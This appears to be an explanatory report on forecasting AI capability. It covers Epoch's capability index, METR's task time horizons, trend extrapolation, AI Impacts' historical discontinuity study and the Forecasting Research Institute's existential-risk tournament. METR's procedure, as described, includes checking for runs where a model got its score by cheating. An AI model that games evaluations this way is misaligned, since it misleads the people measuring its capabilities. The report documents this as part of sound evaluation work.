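Epoch's new fit treats a score of 100% as 99.9%, because under the formula only an infinitely capable model would be expected to score 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that the results depend on this choice. On ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9% would put a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.99% would put it 44 above. Scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect, and Epoch includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%.

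The intervals also leave out some larger sources of uncertainty. Developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and a single score cannot show that a model is good at some things and poor at others. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. Ho and colleagues' scores still predicted most benchmark results fairly well, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

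### METR's time horizon

An ECI of 160 means little to anyone who has not used a model with that score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability in a more intuitive unit, the time a skilled person would need to do the tasks a model can complete. Forecasting panels now predict this measure, and the AI Futures Project uses it in its timelines model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

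1. Pay professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and average the times of those who succeed. (METR uses the geometric mean, which limits the influence of one very slow attempt.)
2. Run the AI model on each task six times.
3. Check for runs where it got the score by cheating.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve of the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
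5. Read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The result is the 50% time horizon. The curve is almost the same as Epoch's, but METR measures each task's difficulty in advance by timing people who complete it, while Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes about half the time. Many readers mistake it for how long the model can work unattended, but models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. METR also times people who are new to the project, as a freelancer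 would be, and its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimates became less precise as models approached the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

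METR responded with a harder set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR (2026) had recalculated the original trend in January and found a doubling time of 196 days. Over two years, a 27-hour horizon would grow to about 360 hours (nine working weeks) at the older rate and about 2,700 hours (more than a working year) at the newer one.

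Extending the measure gets harder as the horizon grows. Timing a 200-hour task means paying several experts for five weeks each, and some of them will fail. METR already estimates the human time for some tasks that nobody has been timed completing. Longer tasks also tend to have no answer that a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR tried tasks of this kind, models asked to design new AI evaluations produced none that its staff considered useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast based on the 3.6-month doubling therefore covers checkable technical work, and applies to research judgment only if the two improve together.

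### From a trend to a forecast

The simplest forecast extends a straight line. Ho and colleagues fitted one to the scores of models that set a record when they came out, and found growth of 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Their units come from an earlier version of the ECI scale, and each is worth about 24 ECI points. Extending the line gave a score of 4.4 in October 2028, about 1.65 units above the level of late 2025. That increase is three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

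To say what such a score would mean, they matched their index to METR's measurements:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The match was good, with an R² of 0.85 on models left out of the fit. Growth of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, so the horizon doubles about every four months. The paper forecast a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

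The line takes no account of what drives progress, so the paper also separated the contribution of compute from that of better algorithms:

C = k ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the capability gained from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Models in the same family share a recipe, so the researchers estimated k by comparing large and small models within a family. Across three families of Meta's Llama models, k averaged 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by about 0.297 a year among the leading models. Dividing that rise by k and exponentiating gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so each year developers needed about one-sixth as much compute to reach the same capability.

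Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, which by this formula adds 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27 units a year. Compute growth and better algorithms together account for roughly the whole trend of 0.55. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would be about half as fast. But the split is very uncertain, because across the three families and their error ranges, the yearly saving in compute from better algorithms could be anything from none to 50-fold.

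Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. A trend line drawn in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated AI progress over the next year, because developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers chose that date as close to the worst case, so the small error is encouraging, but one test over one year is not much evidence that forecasts for 2028 will be accurate.

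### Detecting an acceleration

If AI began to speed up AI research, the trend should steepen. Ho and colleagues used simulated scores to test whether they would notice. They fitted two straight lines joined at a breakpoint chosen by the computer, and flagged an acceleration if the later line was at least twice as steep. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of speed within two to three months.

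The test also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If the chance of a real doubling was 10% beforehand and the test was certain to catch one, the chance after an alarm would still be only about 23%. The paper therefore recommends using the test to prompt further investigation.

On real data, the estimated breakpoint was around April 2024. Growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just below the threshold. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based only on WeirdML. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and compared their predictions for the next six months with the actual results. The curves ranged from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date.

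Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The most accurate predictions came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, and they give very different forecasts if extended for many years. All three measures that sped up consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. Epoch warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

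Using data from September 2026, Epoch AI estimated slopes of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. According to its FAQ on the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

### How the projections had fared by late 2026

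Several of these forecasts can be compared with results from November 2026. The table's figures for Ho and colleagues come from following their line back from October 2028 to November 2026 and converting the units.

| Forecast | Made | Value for late 2026 | Measured in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, ECI | Late 2025 | About 166 | 174 |
| Epoch AI, ECI | September 2026 | 168 (90% interval 164 to 174) | 174 |
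| Ho and colleagues, time horizon | Late 2025 | About 39 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Cotra, time horizon | January 2026 | 24 hours (20th to 80th percentile 15 to 40) | Up to 27 hours |

Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174, according to Bogaart and colleagues. That was eight points above the 2025 projection, or about seven months of growth at the recent rate. Epoch changed its method at about the same time, which could account for part of the gap. The best score also rises in jumps. At the start of September, it was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June. That was nearly three points below the trend line, so a forecaster who looked only at that summer might have announced a slowdown.

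Within two months, Cotra, who has since joined METR, called her own forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). She did so because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By November, however, the highest measurement was close to her original median. METR had changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests caution about revising a forecast because of one measurement near the limit of a test.

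Epoch's report *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, extended the trends in compute, investment and electricity to 2030, then examined what might interrupt them, such as a shortage of training data, power or money. It concluded that growth could probably continue, in which case the frontier models of 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment and gigawatts of power. On that basis, it also extended benchmark results in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather forecasting.

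The inputs have mostly kept pace, judging by OpenAI's power use and Anthropic's spending on compute. Growth in the largest training runs is harder to confirm because developers disclose little about them.

The software projection was too cautious. *AI in 2030* projected that by 2030 AI would fix bugs, add features and solve difficult but well-defined scientific programming problems on its own. Kinniment and colleagues found that by November 2026 public models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on its coding and optimization tasks. Benchmark extrapolation is prone to this kind of error because it can predict the year in which models will solve a benchmark, but not how far beyond it they will be a few years later.

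### Whether "faster" means anything

Most of these claims assume that a one-point gain represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has this property. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal amounts, so it makes sense to say that one day warmed up twice as fast as another. On an ordinal scale, we can tell that one model is better than another but not by how much. If capability measures are ordinal, whether AI progress is speeding up could depend on the choice of scale.

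METR's time horizons show most clearly how the size of an advance depends on the scale used. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719. In minutes, that upgrade was a bigger advance than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, but it was a step of 1.3 doublings. Lewis prefers to count in doublings because the time people need rises steeply as a task gets harder for them. A mathematics student may need weeks for a problem that a professor solves in an hour, and few would call the professor hundreds of times more capable. On this view, exponential growth in time horizons and linear growth in the ECI are the same trend on different scales.

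Epoch takes a stronger position on the ECI. Epoch AI calls the scale linear and says that a 10-point jump should "in theory" be equally impressive anywhere on it, though other things people care about may not rise in step. The formula does give equal steps a definite meaning. It can be rearranged as:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = α(C − D)

Ten more points therefore multiply the ratio of points won to points lost by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI, wherever the model started. These multipliers describe benchmark scores, and they hold only if every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Lewis notes that Epoch's researchers also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted equally well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864. The data therefore can't show which curve is right or the exact effect of a ten-point gain.

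People's impressions of models do not support equal steps very well. On the 2025 index, GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, but many people were more impressed by the earlier advance. Ho and colleagues suggested that people had grown used to the many releases in between, or that data on the older models were too sparse. Lewis takes the mismatch as a sign that the intervals come from the modeling assumptions.

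Changing the curve, however, would probably not remove the acceleration of 2024. Lewis concedes that the choice mainly affects small gaps, since a model's ECI correlates at about 0.97 with its simple rank. A more serious problem is that the benchmarks changed along with the models. Around when reasoning models appeared, researchers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024. If the mix of tests shifted toward what the new models did best, the index would have risen faster even if general progress had not sped up.

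METR's original tasks have a similar break between two groups. About a quarter are very short software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects. Progress appears to speed up around the point where models finish the short tasks and move on to the longer ones. This shared flaw may be why the two measures agree about 2024. WeirdML, a single benchmark throughout, showed no acceleration, as this explanation would predict. Epoch suggests another reason for that result, which is that WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not recently trained for. WeirdML also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too few to rule out a change in slope.

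Lewis calls the case "far from conclusive". The newer benchmarks may be better at separating models, in which case the fit already corrects for their steeper slopes. Refitting the index separately to old and new benchmarks would test this, but Lewis did not do so, and splitting such sparse data might hide a real acceleration. The ideal evidence would be a large, unchanged set of benchmarks that remained informative from 2023 to 2026, but such a set is very hard to find because of saturation.

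The objection applies less to forecasts than to claims about speed. Stretching the axis does not change the date on which models pass a given level, such as 50% success on month-long software tasks. Researchers can also still check predicted benchmark scores, as Epoch did when it compared eight curves. The scale still matters for extrapolation, because a straight line on one axis is a curve on another, and curves that agree over three years of data can be far apart by 2035. Lewis recommends relying where possible on quantities that are meaningful in themselves, such as security incidents, revenue or unemployment.

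## AI Impacts and the search for sudden jumps in past technology

Extending a trend gives good forecasts only while progress stays roughly continuous. If AI gained several decades' worth of capability in one step, a forecaster following benchmark scores would have no warning. One reason Grace (2015) gave for studying the question early is that indicators such as the rate of automation are much less informative if progress is abrupt. AI Impacts therefore set out to count how often other technologies had advanced in sudden jumps.

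AI Impacts calls a sudden jump in technological progress a discontinuity and measures it by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. It classes jumps of ten to a hundred years as moderate and longer ones as large.

### From a suggestion to a number of years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions, according to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. Some came in response to the bounties and others from questions posted on Facebook and Quora. The researchers found a few more by searching Google Images for abrupt graphs and noting their subjects. Around fifty of the suggestions remain unexamined or only partly examined.

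The researchers then needed a measure for each case. For Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, they could use the amount of cotton a worker cleaned in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries. They favored measures that had good data and seemed likely to show a jump, and ruled out contrived ones, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street.

Next, they estimated the earlier rate of progress at each new record. A researcher decided whether progress so far looked linear or exponential, and from what year, then took the average rate over that period. After a single jump they normally kept the old trend, and only after two in a row did they start a new, faster one. The size of a jump is:

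years of discontinuity = (progress since last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since last record

Suppose the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, the trend was 2 units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and subtracting the 5 years that passed gives a 95-year discontinuity. For an exponential trend, the researchers count progress in doublings instead of units. Because they subtract the elapsed time, catching up with the old trend after a century-long stall does not count as a jump.

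The calculated size of a jump can be misleading if the earlier data are sparse or noisy. Columbus's second voyage was so much faster than his first that it counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts attributes this to luck, experience and Columbus knowing where he was going the second time. A researcher therefore reviewed each jump and called it robust if it clearly broke with an established trend.

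### Nuclear weapons as a worked case

The usual measure of an explosive is its relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT that would do the same work as one unit weight of the explosive. Gunpowder scored about 0.5, and over roughly 1,100 years chemists raised the record to about 2, doubling it about every 550 years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb of 1945, scored about 4,500. That increase is 11.1 doublings, which would have taken about 6,100 years at the old rate.

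With more exact data, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years. The number depends heavily on the assumed trend. Fitting a straight line to the same rounded figures would give more than three million years, while keeping the exponential but leaving out gunpowder gives a few thousand. No plausible choice makes the jump disappear. If anything, the comparison understates the jump, because the bomb's weight includes its casing and the chemical explosives were weighed without one.

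In cost, however, the researchers found no clear jump at all:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |

These figures are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which a pilot tells an admiral, just before takeoff, that the bomb cost about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the raw explosive, so finished conventional bombs cost more than the table suggests. Still, the early nuclear bombs were not obviously cheaper per unit of explosive power. They changed warfare anyway because one aircraft could now destroy a city, which neither measure captures directly.

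### What the search found

Grace (2020) reported on 37 trends, or 38 by the count in the post's own summary. Ten events caused robust jumps of more than a century:

| Event | Year | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
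| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
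| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Five more events caused robust jumps of ten to a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior*, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, a 1957 launch of metal pellets into space, and the Burj Khalifa. Another 48 events put a trend at least ten years ahead of the researchers' best guess, but the earlier data were too unclear to make these jumps remarkable.

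AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially revised in April 2020, gives the current count of 88 jumps in 20 of 38 trends. The AI Impacts wiki had the same totals in March 2021, while an older AI Impacts summary counts 68 jumps in 17 trends. The 88 jumps come from only 63 events because one event can break several records. The 1919 flight, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads.

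Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust jump. Trends averaged only 0.001 such jumps a year, or about a 1% chance per decade, but the jumps accounted for about 14% of all progress. Grace concluded that discontinuities were more common than she had thought. She had earlier read too much into the difficulty of finding good examples.

### Where jumps tend to occur

Sixteen of the trends concerned a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that roughly measured how well a product served its purpose, such as cotton cleaned per worker, had a large jump. This difference makes sense if people work steadily on what they care about and only occasionally on a side feature. Shipping lines competed hard over the Atlantic speed record between 1841 and 1909, when progress was mostly incremental.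 AI developers compete just as openly over benchmark scores, so this evidence suggests large jumps in those scores are less likely. But six trends is a very small sample, and the researchers had chosen them partly because they appeared to contain jumps.

The 1919 flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine was already about as fast as an ocean liner, and aircraft kept getting faster, but they couldn't fly far enough to cross the Atlantic. Once their range passed about 1,600 miles, the record for the fastest crossing jumped by sixteen years' worth of speed improvements. Missiles caused the same kind of jump in 1957, and Grace points out that someone watching rocket speeds could have predicted it. An AI forecaster could similarly look for a skill that is improving fast but is useless until another skill, such as reliability over long tasks, catches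 up.

Growth also often sped up after a jump. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that needed checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump in AI should expect faster progress afterward rather than a return to the old rate. This is one reason to run the acceleration tests that Epoch and others apply to AI measures.

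### How far the frequencies carry over to AI

The researchers looked for cases that people already thought were sudden, so the frequencies they found overstate how common jumps are in technology generally. AI Impacts calls the frequencies a loose upper bound. They may not be even that, because the group studied some trends over short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. One of the researchers agreed in discussion with readers that a random sample of trends would be much better evidence, but good historical data exist for few technologies.

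Results also depend on the assumed curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships of the period had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that approaches infinity at a finite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Results depend on the chosen task too. The first Atlantic telegraph needed 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

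One reader objected to measuring jumps in calendar years of progress, because a century of progress is much harder to skip when a technology is already improving quickly. This is a serious problem for AI. At the older of METR's two doubling times, 196 days, ten years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about 400,000. For even a moderate discontinuity, a model with a one-hour horizon would have to be followed directly by one that could do tasks requiring two centuries of full-time human work. A 13-fold jump, equal to two years of progress, would be surprising but wouldn't count.

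Both AI trends in the study were smooth by this standard. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the boom in deep learning, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, which was itself only two years long. The best chess program of 2008 was about four years ahead of its trend. These results rule out very little about AI, because so much can happen in the field in four years.

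Jumps in a measure of a technology often don't coincide with jumps in the technology's effects. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about four decades. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up but was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Penicillin, however, transformed medicine without a discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling. Another reader noted that cars improved for decades while most people ignored them, then replaced horses once they were good enough. AI could likewise disrupt an occupation suddenly while every benchmark rose smoothly.

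The most thorough critic in the comment threads thought the exercise was misguided. The critic argued that anyone free to choose the measure and period can make any invention look smooth or sudden, and that early 20th-century measurements of atomic masses would have given better warning of nuclear weapons than any trend in explosives. A researcher at AI Impacts replied that smooth progress was the usual pattern, not a law, and that exceptions had causes. Enriched uranium was so expensive that the bomb's designers had to skip the usual useless prototypes. Lasers had a comparable physical advantage over ordinary lamps, but trial and error was cheap, and the first laser had little practical use.

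The critic is right that calculating from known physics is better than extrapolating. But AI forecasters have nothing equivalent to the atomic masses, so they have to use weaker evidence. They can reasonably use the frequencies as a first guess, and should let specific evidence about AI override it.

### AI Impacts' own view of AGI

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the arguments for expecting a discontinuity one at a time. The group concludes that no argument it has seen justifies putting the probability of a large discontinuity near AGI much above the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies, though it considers the question open.

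The best-known argument is the intelligence explosion. AI that can do AI research would speed up its own improvement, and each step would make the next one faster. AI Impacts replied that feedback loops are common but very rarely run far enough to dominate the world, so we would need a particular reason to expect this one to do so. It said that quantitative models showing very fast growth would strengthen the argument, and Open Philanthropy's researchers later built models of fast AI takeoff. An explosion might also not count as a discontinuity, because each step could be only slightly faster than the last. *Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?* therefore distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is continuous but fast, though people living through either might notice little difference.

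Others expect a jump because intelligence may depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet. AI Impacts answers that people have discovered many simple ideas before, and discontinuities are still rare. Another argument, from evolution, is that a small change from the brains of other apes gave humans enormous power. AI Impacts replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, and that humans may owe their success more to sharing ideas through language than to individual intelligence.

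Another argument for a sudden jump is that developers could run huge numbers of copies as soon as they had one AGI. AI Impacts replies that this is true of all software, and that each new program normally replaces one that was slightly worse. This reply works only if AI just short of AGI is already widely used. AI Impacts accepts that copying could amplify a jump with some other cause.

Some people also expect a threshold at which slightly more capable AI becomes vastly more valuable. One counterargument is to imagine a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful above a certain bullet speed. Manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so value for money would rise gradually even though the speed jumped. The cost figures for nuclear weapons fit this account, but they are a single case with poor data.

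People sometimes cite nuclear weapons as a precedent for sudden AI progress. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that this analogy usually refers to the moment when a single pile of uranium goes from almost inert to highly reactive. The 7,000-year jump in bombs is therefore no evidence for that analogy.

Several of these replies depend on discontinuities being rare. AI Impacts wrote them by early 2018, when it had verified only about five. It has since counted far more but has not revised its conclusion. A 1% chance of a discontinuity per decade, in trends chosen because they seemed likely to jump, is still low, so the conclusion may well hold, but "extremely low" is now an overstatement.

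### Other research, the surveys and the group today

AI Impacts has also used analogy on smaller questions. In *Hardware and AI Timelines* (2020), it reported that a short search for people who had acted early against a distant risk found no clear examples. It also tracked the price of computer memory, which fell about tenfold every five years from 1957 to 2020 but much more slowly after 2010. It reviewed whether research departments become more productive as they grow and found that this varied. In *Discontinuous Progress*, independent researcher Nuño Sempere took up one of the group's suggested projects and examined ship sizes and the time needed to sail around the world.

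The group's surveys of AI researchers are much better known than this work. It surveyed 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Journalists and policymakers want to know what the people building AI expect, and few others have surveyed so many of them so often. Pillay (2024) credited Grace with giving the public some sense of researchers' views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported the 2023 survey's results, which gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of all occupations becoming fully automatable only by 2116. The two milestones are similar in meaning, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on wording. Headlines mostly reported a 5% chance of human extinction, which drew criticism such as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic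 Risks*. AI Impacts responds in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey was asked the question in two different ways, and that the median answer was 5% on most versions and 10% on one. This supports the figure as a report of opinion, but doesn't show that AI researchers are good at estimating such a risk.

AI Impacts now consists of only Grace and two support staff, and is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, on the 2024 survey, is its newest large result. Its recent blog posts are mostly essays on AI risk and notes on survey methods. Most of its work from before 2023, including the discontinuity cases, is now in a reference wiki. The discontinuity investigation contains no AI result from after 2018, so AI Impacts has not measured whether the large language models of the 2020s caused a discontinuity.

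## The Forecasting Research Institute's panels of experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) puts the same questions to experts and to superforecasters, who usually have no special knowledge of AI. It has the experts explain their answers and pays for accuracy where it can. In FRI's first large study, the two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, whereas researchers answer AI Impacts' surveys once, without discussing their answers.

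### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, described the study's origins to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Karger and Tetlock had found personal estimates of the risks to humanity, such as those in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, but no systematic survey of many people. Earlier definitions of harm from AI ranged from people being annoyed by it to human extinction, so the organizers spent about six months writing definitions before the tournament opened in June 2022.

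The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two numbers, which doesn't fit the dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of two versions of the tournament paper, quotes the final version's count of 72 superforecasters and 39 experts who completed every stage. Combined with the dropout rates, those counts imply starting groups of 89 and 80.

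About 500 people applied, and FRI's analysts picked out the experts by their publications and work history. Karger called the result a convenience sample of people willing to give four months to the project. In the discussion of FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a reader noted that about 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI catastrophe is common. The experts' forecasts therefore can't stand in for those of AI researchers in general.

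Everyone estimated the chance that AI, nuclear war and other dangers would cause human extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. They also estimated the chance of a catastrophe, which FRI defined as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. Each participant then answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost. The tournament had four stages:

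1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and they revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts could argue with each other, then asked for new forecasts.
4. Each team read the other teams' forecasts and reasons, and its members revised once more.

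By the end, participants had written about five million words of explanation.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

FRI held money in escrow to reward accurate short-run forecasts in 2024 and 2030. This doesn't work for 2100, since few people will try harder now for $10 that they might collect in 78 years. For the long-run questions, FRI therefore asked participants for their own probability and for separate predictions of what superforecasters and experts would answer. It paid them for the accuracy of those predictions.

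This method is intersubjective, which means it scores a forecast against a group's answers instead of against an event. A forecaster who can't see those answers but expects the group to reason well should look for the best available answer and assume the group will find it too. The method fails if the forecaster expects the group to be wrong. For example, someone who believes the risk is 20% but expects superforecasters to say 1% earns most by writing 1%. FRI therefore uses participants' own probabilities, which it did not pay for, in its headline results.

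Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, in three groups of 500. One group gave forecasts with no reward, another earned money for matching the real outcomes, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unpaid one. But the test used short-run questions with known answers, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasts for 2100.

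FRI also offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other people's forecasts well. Those who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may be slight evidence for the lower estimates, but people tend to assume that others agree with them. Most participants thought extinction unlikely, so anyone who shared that view and assumed the others did too would have scored well.

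### A gap that four months of argument did not close

The table shows median forecasts for 2100. In the AI and nuclear rows, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

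FRI reported that experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between their extinction estimates was nearly the same for AI (eight to one) as for nuclear war (seven to one). Something more general than AI seems to have divided them. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Karger thought this could reflect a view of how fragile the world is, but the data can't distinguish such a view from general optimism or pessimism.

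The organizers hoped that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would lead to a shared estimate, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explained, but hardly anyone changed their forecast. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argued that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if they looked for evidence that confirmed their views when there was little risk of embarrassing feedback. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried others were.

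Several participants blamed the format, in which they debated in written comment threads with teammates they knew mostly by username. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the subject in the meantime. About half the experts left before the end. According to *Deep Analysis*, the organizers concede in the published paper that letting participants know who held which position may have been a mistake, because people change their minds more easily in private.

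Anyone using the results still has to choose between the experts' forecasts and the superforecasters'. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treated the tournament as "the gold standard" for estimating future biological catastrophes, but warned that the forecasts might still be wrong and that the two groups disagreed substantially.

### How the early forecasts turned out

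By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 questions were known. FRI published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarized them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. FRI counted 172 questions in total, presumably treating each date as a separate question.

Overall, neither the experts nor the superforecasters were clearly more accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which is not statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but both expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

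| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each of the four rows and multiplying the results gives about 65. If the outcomes were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models in general would have missed all four, so the outcomes are far from independent and the experts' advantage is much smaller.

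The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Experts were also further off on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They had expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

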